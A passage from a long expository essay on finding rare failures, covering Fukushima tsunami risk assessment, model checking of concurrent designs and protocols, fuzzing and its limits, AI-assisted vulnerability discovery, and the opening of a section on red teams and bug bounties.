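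TEPCO also had warnings that did not depend on the 2002 method. In July 2002 a government research body concluded that a tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. According to TEPCO's chronology, there was no model of such an earthquake for that area, and the civil engineers' society planned to address the question in a new probabilistic method.

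TEPCO tried that method in 2006. In *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, its engineers gave different weights to competing assumptions about future tsunamis, calculated a hazard curve for each combination, and averaged the curves. They stated that a tsunami could exceed the height a plant was designed for. But methods for estimating fragility and the response of the whole plant were still under development, so they had only the first part of a safety assessment, without a core damage frequency.

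In 2008 TEPCO calculated how large a tsunami would reach the site if the earthquake the government body had described struck off Fukushima. The result was up to about 15.7 metres, nearly three times the 2002 level. TEPCO responded by asking the civil engineers' society to reconsider its method. The 15.7-metre result became public only after the accident. TEPCO's chronology mentions the calculation but omits the height, although it gives heights for the company's 2002 and 2009 evaluations.

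The company also looked into the Jogan tsunami of 869, which the scientist Satake had been studying. It searched for sediment from that tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. Meanwhile, in 2009, it repeated its evaluation with the 2002 method, got a maximum of 6.1 metres, and prepared for that. In March 2011 it explained the matter to the regulator. On 11 March a tsunami of more than 13 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

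Neither TEPCO nor the government body had expected an earthquake as large as the one in 2011. But three years earlier, TEPCO had calculated a tsunami height similar to that of 2011, and it had not protected the plant against it. The company had some reason for doubt, because the evidence was disputed and Satake's own paper called for more surveys. Still, it could have taken partial precautions while it waited. Watertight doors around the batteries, or a spare generator on high ground, would have been worth having even if the chance of such a tsunami was small.

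A finished safety assessment might not have persuaded TEPCO to act. Sugino and colleagues' older model included the government body's earthquake scenarios off Fukushima, and it still put the chance of a tsunami like that of 2011 at less than 1 in a million per year. Their figures are for a point in deep water, so one can't compare them directly with a height at the plant. But an analyst with such a number could easily have used it to argue for doing nothing. Working out what would happen if the earthquake struck, without estimating how likely it was, gave the better warning.

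### Floods that analysts had ruled out

NRC staff later reviewed the accident for lessons about the method in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016). They say that before Fukushima, analysts had generally discounted floods from outside the plant, and they warn against ruling out a hazard too early or dismissing events at foreign plants or plants of a different design.

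Analysts had already had a good opportunity to learn this from a storm that hit the Blayais plant in France in December 1999. High winds cut off power from the grid, then waves on top of a high tide came over the dyke and flooded two units, disabling some of their emergency pumps. The chance that this event would damage a core was apparently more than 1 in 1,000. Yet the event had little effect on most safety analysts until after Fukushima.

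Siu and colleagues (2016) also criticise what they call "game over" modelling, in which analysts assume that any flood above a certain height will destroy the core. This makes a higher sea wall look better than it is and other defences look useless. In the invented example, an analyst who treated 8 metres as "game over" and ignored everything below it would estimate the total risk at 4 in 10,000, reasonably close to the correct figure of 5.1 in 10,000. But sealing the conduit would appear to achieve nothing, because it helps only in the smaller floods the analyst left out.

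Smaller floods are also a hazard. At the Onagawa plant in 2011, the tsunami did not rise above the level of the site, but it got past a barrier and caused significant flooding when the plant had also lost several power lines. The American walkdowns also showed that seals could fail in floods well below the height that the plants were built to withstand.

At both Onagawa and Blayais, one cause led to two kinds of damage. An analyst who treats loss of grid power and flooding as independent, and so multiplies their probabilities, will greatly underestimate the chance of both happening. Timing also matters, because the second problem may come hours later, when staff are already busy with the first. Siu and colleagues (2016) thought that fully analyzing all such combinations was beyond normal practice at the time.

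Assessments also usually covered one reactor at a time, and TEPCO's emergency procedures assumed that an accident would affect only one. At Fukushima, problems at one reactor made problems at others worse. Trucks carrying generators began to arrive about six hours after the plant lost power, but workers didn't get power to any of Unit 2's systems until the next afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion in Unit 1 damaged the equipment and connections. The accident also outlasted the two or three days that analysts typically simulated. Grid power did not return to the plant for more than nine days.

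### How far to trust the numbers

The best argument for PSA is that people have to choose what to fix, and doing the calculation requires them to state their reasons. It can show that a cheap seal would reduce risk more than an expensive wall, or that a second generator adds little protection if both are in the same basement. The estimate of total risk doesn't have to be exact for these comparisons to be useful.

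The totals deserve much less trust. For some hazards, there is no agreed way to calculate them. The NRC acknowledges, for instance, that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the chance that a dam fails in good weather when that chance is about 1 in a million per year or lower. Near misses also help correct the totals less than one might hope. When NRC staff estimate how close a past event came to damaging a core, they consider what would have happened if more equipment had broken down, but not what would have happened if the flood had been higher. As Siu and colleagues (2018) note, a flood that stopped just short of vital equipment can therefore look unimportant. As the "game over" example shows, even the ranking of repairs can be wrong if an analyst leaves out a whole class of events.

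TEPCO now does the kind of full tsunami assessment that it lacked before 2011. Japan's Atomic Energy Society published its first standard for these assessments nine months after the accident. *Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant* (Souma, Imai and colleagues, 2026) describes TEPCO's work on Unit 7 of that plant, on Japan's west coast. In the 2013 model, the core damage frequency from tsunamis was 2.1 in 10,000 per year without sea walls, watertight doors and the other new safety measures, and about 1 in 10 million with them. In a more detailed model finished in 2024, the frequency with these measures was 2.3 in 10 million. The estimate rose because closer analysis of how water would spread through the site showed that a somewhat lower tsunami could flood the reactor building.

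A number like 2.3 in 10 million, or about 1 in 4 million, is hard to interpret. The analysts work for the plant's owner, and an error in the hazard curve as large as the one Sugino and colleagues found would raise the figure to about 1 in 4,000. TEPCO's engineers took the lessons of Fukushima into account when they drew the new curve, so an error of that size is less likely now, but nobody can check the curve against experience.

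Their list of what contributes most to the risk is easier to use. It ranks each item by how much the total risk would fall if that item never failed. Tsunami damage to the sea wall and the transformers comes first, followed closely by people leaving watertight doors open. TEPCO is considering buzzers on the doors and an alarm in the control room.

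## Checking every state of a design by computer

Nuclear analysts have to leave out many combinations of events because there are too many to work through. Engineers designing a chip or a computer program can sometimes have a computer check every combination. In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified description of the system (the model) and a rule that it should obey (the property). A program called a model checker then searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks the rule. *Turing Lecture* (Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, 2009), written by three of the method's inventors, traces it to work in the United States and France in the early 1980s. Model checking is most useful when several things happen at once, because the faults then often depend on exact timing that tests rarely reproduce.

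### Two processes and a counter

Suppose two processes, A and B, each add one to a shared counter. Each does this in two steps: it reads the number, then writes back that number plus one. The counter starts at 0 and should end at 2. The four steps can happen in six orders:

| Order of steps | Final count |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
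| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

In four of the six, both processes read 0 before either of them writes. Both then write 1, and one update disappears.

To find this fault with a model checker, the engineer writes the model, which here is only the reading and writing steps, and then the property that the counter is at 2 when both processes have finished. A state of the model consists of the counter's value, how far each process has got, and any number a process is holding. The checker begins at the starting state, works out every step that could come next, and does the same for each new state until it finds no new ones. This example has 12 states. In one of them both processes have finished and the counter is at 1, so the checker prints the steps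 that led there, called a counterexample. According to Emerson and colleagues, some people use model checking just to get counterexamples.

The engineer reads the counterexample, corrects the design and runs the check again. One correction is to add a lock, which a process must take before it reads and release after it writes.

The rule about the final count is a safety property, which forbids something bad. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as B finishing. Engineers need both kinds, because a system that does nothing never breaks a safety property. If A crashes while holding the lock, B waits forever. This breaks the liveness property but not the safety property, since the two processes never both finish with the wrong count. The checker can find this failure only if the engineer included crashes in the model.

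### Too many states

Ten processes take twenty steps. Twenty steps could come in 20! orders, but each process has to read before it writes, which halves the number once for each process:

$$\frac{20!}{2^{10}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{15}$$

A computer that tried a million orders a second would need about 75 years to try them all. Only 3.6 million of these orders give the right count, but testers can still miss the fault because a process normally writes a tiny fraction of a second after it reads, and another process rarely gets in between. Tests therefore mostly repeat the few harmless orders.

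A model checker saves a lot of work by tracking states rather than orders, since many orders lead to the same state. Each process has either not started, read the number, or finished, so ten processes have 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations of stages. Twenty processes have about 3.5 billion, and the numbers they hold add more states. In general, $n$ processes with $m$ states each can have $m^n$ combined states, which is called the state explosion problem. A checker that stores states one by one can handle roughly a million.

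If the processes are identical, symmetry shrinks the 59,049 combinations to 66, because only the number that have finished matters, not which ones.

In symbolic checking, the computer stores a compact description of a set of states instead of listing each one. For example, the description "at least one process has not finished" covers all but one of the 59,049 combinations. Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realized in 1987 that this would let computers check much larger systems. Researchers soon checked systems with more than 10<sup>20</sup> states, and later refinements raised that to more than 10<sup>120</sup>.

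Bounded checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. The computer turns the question "can the system break the rule within $k$ steps?" into a large logical formula and searches for a solution. Emerson and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 memory elements in which this method found a 37-step bug in 69 seconds. If the search finds nothing, a longer counterexample may still exist. The counter's fault takes four steps, so a search limited to three would miss it.

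Finally, engineers use abstraction, or leaving out detail. If they follow strict rules, the simpler model can do everything the real system can and perhaps more, so any property that holds in every run of the model also holds in the real system. But a counterexample may be a false alarm, because the real system might not be able to follow those steps. If so, the engineers put some detail back and try again. In practice, people often simplify by hand without proving that the model still contains the real system's faults.

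### Faults that reviewers and testers had missed

An early success was finding errors in Futurebus+, a standard for connecting processors to memory. Each processor keeps its own copies of shared data, and a protocol has to stop it from using outdated copies. Engineers had worked on the protocol since 1988 but had checked it only informally. In 1992 Clarke and his students modelled it and found several errors that nobody had noticed. Clarke and Wing (1996), in *Formal Methods*, believe this was the first time an automatic tool had found errors in a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. They also describe a project at AT&T in which five engineers found 112 errors in the design of telephone software. About 55% of the original requirements were logically inconsistent, so no program could have satisfied all of them.

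Model checking can also find faults in very short designs. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, two computer users confirm each other's identity by exchanging secret numbers, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read them. Alice sends Bob a number. Bob returns it with one of his own, and Alice sends Bob's number back. Only Alice could have read Bob's number, so Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

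*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) showed how to break a protocol that had been in print for 17 years and had a published proof that it was sound. Alice starts a session with Mallory, an ordinary but dishonest user, by sending him a number. Mallory passes it on to Bob and pretends to be Alice. Bob replies with a number of his own, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read the reply, but he forwards it to Alice, who thinks it came from him and sends Bob's number back encrypted for Mallory. Mallory decrypts the number and sends it to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice.

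The fix was to add Bob's name to his reply, so that Alice would notice it hadn't come from Mallory. Lowe ran the check again and found no attack, but only for a tiny system in which Alice and Bob each take part once. He then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. Without a proof like this, checking a small system doesn't rule out attacks on a larger one.

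Amazon's engineers began using model checking in 2011 on the services in which customers store their data. They wrote their models in TLA+, a language designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and based on simple mathematics. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that they used it on ten large systems. One was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Rath, who had designed the copying mechanism, had already tested it with lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had found several bugs by writing informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model. The model checker found that the database could lose data if certain failures and recoveries happened between other operations. The shortest sequence of events that led to this loss had 35 steps.

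Even a 35-step coincidence can be worth worrying about in a system that handles enough requests. By 2013 another Amazon service, S3, was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, something that happens once in a billion requests happens about every fifteen minutes.

Rath is convinced that more reviews and testing wouldn't have exposed the DynamoDB fault. Nobody can check that, but another Amazon case gives some idea of what testing can do. Several reviews missed a bug in an algorithm, and testing took months to find it. An engineer who had just learned TLA+ wrote a model of the algorithm, and the checker found the bug in seconds. The engineer then added the team's reviewed repair to the model, and the checker showed that the same problem could still happen in another way.

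Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers at every level got useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks. But Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, say that many engineers struggled with it once its use spread beyond the first teams, and that Amazon now also uses P, a language closer to ordinary programming. (Brooker co-wrote both papers.) Amazon's engineers used P to remove several design bugs while changing S3 so that reading a file always returns the latest version.

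Brooker and Desai also expect AI systems to help developers write models and specifications. This could make the method much faster, since writing the model often takes longer than checking it. But a design can pass a check against a wrong specification, so someone would still have to make sure that the AI system's specification matched what people wanted.

Chip makers have a particularly strong reason to check designs, because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. Intel's engineers recorded 7,855 logic bugs before making the first Pentium 4 processors. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) reports that formal verification, mostly model checking, found just over 100 of them. Bentley thought Intel's other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of those. One of these bugs made the chip round certain multiplications wrongly. With random numbers,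 the error would appear about once in 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiplications, so a tester doing a billion a second would wait about 16,000 years on average. Customers don't multiply random numbers, so one of them might have met it much sooner. Bentley compares it to the division fault that led to the recall of an earlier Pentium in 1994.

### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 a program called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft as an experiment. Less than a day later the program stopped carrying out commands because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

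NASA researchers had found the same kind of fault in another part of the program two years earlier. In 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and checked it, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent*. They found four timing faults and one harmless inefficiency. All five were also in the real code, so there were no false alarms. Writing the model took about twelve person-weeks and checking it took about one.

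One of the faults was in a task that watched for problems on the spacecraft. The task checked whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, went to sleep until the next signal. If a signal came after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it. The researchers suggested having the task check and go to sleep in a single step that nothing could interrupt.

The fault that occurred in flight followed the same pattern, but programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check ended. The fault had never caused trouble in more than 300 hours of testing the whole system on the ground. The 1997 researchers were only trying out the method and had neither the job nor the resources to check the whole program. Still, they had described the pattern, and it would have been worth searching later code for it.

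After the failure, the researchers tried to find the fault without talking to the flight team, knowing only that it involved communication between two particular processes. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and within a weekend another group had modelled them and found the deadlock. Some of them had recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped a lot. The flight team had meanwhile found the fault and written a repair, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because they considered the repair insufficiently tested and the fault very unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent completed the rest of its goals that Friday.

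### What a checked design can still get wrong

Intel later relied much more on formal methods. For the Core i7, it replaced most of the usual testing of the part of the chip that does the calculations with symbolic simulation, a relative of model checking. Engineers feed symbols rather than particular numbers through the circuit, so one run can cover a huge number of inputs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) puts the work at about twenty person-years, roughly what testing would have needed. Three bugs still reached the first chips, fewer than in any other major part of the design.

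One of those three misses happened because the specification treated a condition that mattered as unimportant. Another happened because the engineers hadn't yet checked the relevant circuit when the design went to the factory. In the third, the circuit followed the agreed protocol for working with the memory circuits, but the protocol was wrong.

A checker can't look for violations of a rule nobody has written down. Intel's engineers had mainly checked that instructions gave the right results. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of stealing data from processors whose results are correct. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes how Intel's engineers then adapted their existing tools to look for leaks.

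Some failures are hard to express as rules. Suppose a server slows down for a moment. Customers' computers get no answer in time and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. It may still answer every request eventually, so the liveness property holds, but to customers the service is down. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict such a slowdown with TLA+. Brooker and Desai call these failures one of the biggest causes of downtime in cloud services, and say that Amazon increasingly studies them with simulations.

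The model also contains assumptions about the world outside the system. Lowe's attack works only because Mallory is a user Alice is willing to talk to, so a model that treats every attacker as an outsider would have missed it. Intel's engineers turned their assumptions about the rest of the chip into automatic checks and ran them during simulations of the whole chip. Many of the assumptions needed correcting.

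Even if the model and the properties are right, programmers can make mistakes when they turn the design into code. Newcombe and colleagues admit that they don't know whether Amazon's code matches the designs they checked. Engineers also usually model only part of a service. For example, the Amazon outage of October 2025 began in software that manages DynamoDB's network addresses, not in the copying mechanism that Rath had checked.

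Amazon has since built a tool, PObserve, that compares records of what a running system did with what its specification allows. This can reveal mismatches between code and design, but only in situations that have come up. For Cedar, a language for setting permissions in computer systems, Amazon's engineers wrote one version of Cedar in a language designed for proofs, proved that it had certain security properties, and tested whether the version customers use gives the same answers.

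## Feeding programs unexpected inputs: fuzzing

Whereas a model checker searches a description of a program, a fuzzer runs the program itself on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs and records any that make it crash. Programmers don't have to write a specification first, because almost any program should at least not crash. This makes fuzzing practical for software that nobody would model formally, and it has uncovered tens of thousands of bugs. But serious faults have remained in some programs after years of fuzzing.

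### How a fuzzer works

Suppose a programmer wants to fuzz a library that opens image files. The programmer writes a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library as if it were an image. The programmer then collects a few real images, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random (such as by flipping some bits or deleting a section), and runs the harness on the result. It can often do this hundreds or thousands of times a second.

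Random changes alone are unlikely to reach some parts of the code. Suppose the library has a faulty routine for an old kind of colour table, and runs it only when the file contains four particular bytes that none of the seeds contain. A random guess at four bytes has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Most modern fuzzers therefore record which code each input runs. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and keeps changing it. If the library compares the four bytes one at a time, an input with the right first byte reaches the check on the second, so the fuzzer keeps that input and then only has to guess the second byte. Each byte takes about 256 guesses, so all four take about 1,000, counting only guesses in the right part of the file.

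Fuzzers usually measure progress by edge coverage. An edge is a jump from one block of instructions to another, and edge coverage is the share of these jumps that the tests have triggered.

Many faults don't crash a program. It may read a few bytes past the end of an image and carry on with whatever it finds there. Programmers build the program with sanitizers, which add checks that stop it as soon as such a fault occurs. They then sort the crashes, a step called triage. Thousands of crashing inputs can have the same cause, so software first groups them by where the program stopped. A person then works out each group's cause and decides whether an attacker could exploit it.

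### Why full coverage isn't enough

*Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, an article from the code-hosting company GitHub, gives an example of a bug that coverage doesn't reveal. A function in a web server divides by 4,312 minus a number called the padding, which the visitor's computer sends. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without an error. But if the padding is 4,312, the function divides by zero and the server crashes.

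If the padding were a random 16-bit number, it would have 65,536 possible values, and the chance of hitting the bad one in 1,910 tries would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{65{,}536}\right)^{1910} \approx 2.9\%$$

A single run executed every line of the function, but a 95% chance of finding the bug would take about 197,000 tries, by the rule of three. For a 32-bit number, it would take about 13 billion.

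Edge coverage also doesn't record the order in which a program runs its code. If a program passes a file through several plug-ins that change shared data, running them in a different order can produce a different result without adding any new edges. Some fuzzers can record which code ran just before each edge. GitHub's researcher also had the fuzzer divide the range of an important number into intervals and count reaching a new interval as reaching new code, so it would keep inputs that produced unusual values. This multiplies the number of things to explore, so testers can do it for only a few numbers, and they have to guess which ones matter.

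Low coverage is much easier to interpret, because tests can't find a fault in code that they never run.

### What OSS-Fuzz found and missed

Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz widely used open-source software for free. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. *Raise or Check?* (2026) counts 1,320 projects by August 2025. The service normally rebuilds each project once a day, and it also checks that old bugs haven't come back.

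People might have found some of these bugs without fuzzing, but many had already gone unnoticed for some time. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, found that a substantial number of the bugs existed before continuous fuzzing began, and that fuzzing tended to expose them early.

OSS-Fuzz also misses bugs. GStreamer, which plays video and audio on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses. Some projects in OSS-Fuzz fail to build, so the service isn't fuzzing them at all. The researcher thinks developers often assume Google is protecting them once they have signed up, and stop paying attention.

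Poppler, which displays PDF files, had a respectable 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But the Linux document viewers that use Poppler also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an old format of scanned documents, which OSS-Fuzz's build didn't include. The researcher found a critical vulnerability there, and a colleague used it to show that an attacker could take over a computer if its user opened a malicious file. More than three years of fuzzing also missed vulnerabilities in Exiv2, which reads and writes the information that cameras attach to photographs. People who fuzz media software concentrate on the code that reads files, because attackers send files to be read, and had neglected the code that writes them.

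More harnesses would help in all of these cases. The researcher aims for over 90% coverage before trying anything else. He or she reaches that level partly by making memory requests and file reads fail on purpose, because the code that handles such failures rarely runs otherwise.

Other faults are hard to reach with any harness. One vulnerability in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes, but the popular fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte because large ones slow it down. Another, in Poppler, appears only after a counter has increased about four billion times. This took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers typically allow each run 1 to 10 milliseconds.

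Fuzzers are also poor at finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without crashing. For example, a compression library might return a file that differs slightly from the original. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these rules are often implicit, so automated tools have nothing to check against. Programmers can get round this if they have two programs that should give the same answers, because any difference means at least one of them has a fault. Amazon's engineers did this when they compared two versions of Cedar.

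### When to stop

A fuzzer never finishes, so someone has to decide when to turn it off. The time since the last discovery is a poor guide, because it can change enormously from one minute to the next. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a better method from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. Each input counts as an animal, and the path it takes through the program counts as its species. If $f_1$ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, and $n$ is the number of inputs so far, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about

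$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. To see why it works, suppose the inputs arrived in random order, so each was equally likely to come last. The last input found a new path only if no other input took the same path. That is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs, so the chance that the last input found a new path was $f_1/n$, and the chance for the next one is about the same.

Böhme ran AFL on a library that reads JPEG images:

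| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The fuzzer was still worth running after 12 hours. By 24 hours, it had taken an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and six more days added only about two percentage points.

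There were no crashes, and any input that exposed a new fault would have counted as a discovery, so the Good–Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit for the same run, about 2 in 100 million, but it doesn't measure how much the fuzzer is still discovering. Both calculations treat the inputs as a random sample, although a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose new inputs. Böhme tested the Good–Turing estimate on six programs and found it reasonably accurate despite this, and more accurate with more inputs.

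The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer could produce from these seeds with this harness. A fuzzer that reaches only 19% of GStreamer could give a very low estimate while the other 81% stayed untested. The estimate is also of little use for judging the risk from attackers, who don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a trillion crashes a server, ordinary users may never send it, but an attacker who knows about it can send it every time.

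Adding more computers helps less than one might expect. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed over four years of processor time on nearly 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in the same time could require doubling the number of machines again. This is because fuzzing finds the easy bugs first. Suppose one input in a million triggers the easiest bug, one in two million the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then finds about one more bug.

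In one hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five more. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another bug. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different fuzzer.

### What AI changed

AI can write the harnesses that people haven't written. In 2024 Google reported that harnesses written by a language model had covered over 370,000 new lines of code in 272 OSS-Fuzz projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, where it had probably been for two decades, and Google says the existing harnesses couldn't have found it. Another was in a function that already had its own harness, so the improvement didn't come only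 from reaching new lines.

AI can also write inputs that random changes are very unlikely to produce. The US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The winner, Team Atlanta, later ran a more controlled test of its method, described in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*. The team collected 54 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, of which 19 were real, 20 came from the contest and 15 were seeded faults based on real ones. An ordinary fuzzer, Jazzer, triggered eight of them in 12 hours on three processor cores. With 50 cores and 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing, it again triggered eight.

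If each doubling had found one more bug, the bigger run would have found about five more. But in half the programs, coverage had reached 95% of its final level within 15 minutes. In 25 cases even the bigger run never reached the vulnerable code, and in 21 others it reached the code without triggering the fault. Many of the faults needed a carefully structured input, such as a valid archive containing a file with a malicious name.

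Team Atlanta then added language-model agents that read the code and wrote such inputs. The best version triggered 41 of the 54. A version with a cheaper, openly available model triggered 35 for $392, while the bigger run of Jazzer alone had cost $3,264. Seven vulnerabilities needed both the agents and the fuzzer. In one case, an agent wrote an archive that was almost right, and Jazzer's random changes turned it into one that triggered the bug. The team tested its own system on its own collection of bugs, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of the real ones, so the count of 41 may overstate how well the system would do on other bugs. But the system also found three unknown vulnerabilities during the contest, and contamination of the training data can't explain why extra computing didn't help Jazzer.

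More recent AI systems often find bugs mainly by reading code. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL's developers announced 12 new vulnerabilities, three of which dated from 1998–2000. The company AISLE says its AI system found all 12, in a statement in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). OpenSSL rated only one as high severity, but experts had audited this code for two decades and fuzzed it for millions of processor-hours. Such a record is probably the best evidence available that a fault wouldn't have come to light soon anyway.

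Reading code helps most with logic bugs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs. Given only the faulty code, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing it and none by AI-assisted fuzzing. When the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20 by review and one by fuzzing. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the rule. The later Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rule, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found one. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt and needed only one correct input to succeed, so the test reveals little about false alarms. In separate work, the researchers found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and other programs.

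Fuzzers are still useful alongside AI systems. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, a specialised fuzzer called Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and an AI system called BigSleep found 45. About 25% of the bugs were found by both. The method behind that estimate tends to miss overlaps, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of about 60%. Either way, each system found many bugs that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both.

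AI may eventually replace random testing with proof for some code. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for 239 OSS-Fuzz harnesses, no input smaller than 64 megabytes can crash the program in a simplified model of a computer. That is a much stronger guarantee than any number of clean fuzzing runs can give. But a proof about a harness doesn't cover code that the harness never calls, and the size limit would exclude a fault like libxml2's, which needs two gigabytes of input.

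### More bugs than people can fix

A fuzzer's report comes with an input that crashes the program, so false alarms are rare. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts OSS-Fuzz's false-alarm rate near zero and contrasts it with AI scanners, which often report problems that aren't real. Fuzzers' reports still take work to review. Of the vulnerability reports filed for V8, 37 of Fuzzilli's 178 and 45 of BigSleep's 95 led to their own fixes. The rest were duplicates, described intended behaviour, or led to no separate fix.

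Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and AI has changed their workload twice. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an early flood of polite, confident and worthless reports. One described a crash that had never happened, in a function that didn't exist. The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. The reports kept coming, but by the autumn most were good. This was an improvement, but good reports take longer to assess, from hours to days each. Many describe ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, or repeat what someone else with the same tool has already sent.

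In the autumn of 2026, the programmer who maintains the code-analysis tool radare2 as a hobby signed up for a free AI scan by Anthropic. The project had been through years of fuzzing and other checks, but it still received 372 reports in one email, each with a way to reproduce the fault. In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer, who writes as pancake (2026), describes seeing no false alarms among them. The project's policy was to disclose and fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

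Large companies have the same difficulty. A ProPublica investigation on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page found that an Anthropic model turned up 90 critical bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026 alone, and that Microsoft couldn't fix its software as fast as the model found bugs. Until someone fixes a bug and users install the repair, an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

The obvious response is to have AI write the repairs too. In July 2026, OSS-Fuzz began attaching AI-written repairs to some of its reports after automatic tests and, for now, a review by Google's engineers, which seems wise. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities in various ways. The models seldom removed every known way to exploit the fault without also changing what the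 program did, and some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. These cases were unusually hard, and AI can do better. OpenSSL's developers accepted the AI system's own repairs for five of the 12 vulnerabilities announced in January.

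## Inviting outsiders to attack: red teams and bug bounties

Fuzzing can find inputs that make a program misbehave, but a human attacker wants something specific and will take any route to it, such as using an old password or persuading a receptionist to help. Organisations look for these routes with red teams and bug bounties. A red team is a group authorised to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, and a bug bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw. AI companies now use both on their models.

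### How a red-team exercise works

Suppose a bank wants to know whether criminals could use its transfer system to send themselves money. Its managers first set an objective for the red team, such as getting far enough to approve a false payment without sending it. They then agree with the team on rules of engagement: which offices and computers it may attack, what it must leave alone, and whom to phone if something breaks.

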